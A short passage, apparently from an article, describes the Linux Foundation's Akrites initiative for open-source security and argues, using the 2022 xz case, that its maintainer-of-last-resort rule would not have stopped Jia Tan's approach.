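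Akrites could help more with that. The Linux Foundation says its members, which include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, will contribute engineers as well as money, and share one team and one process for handling reports. Akrites will also act as maintainer of last resort for critical packages but, according to a post on the Openwall mailing list (2026), only for those with no active maintainer. In 2022 xz still had one, because Collin was answering his email and merging patches. Under that rule he would have stayed in charge, and Jia Tan could still have offered to help.
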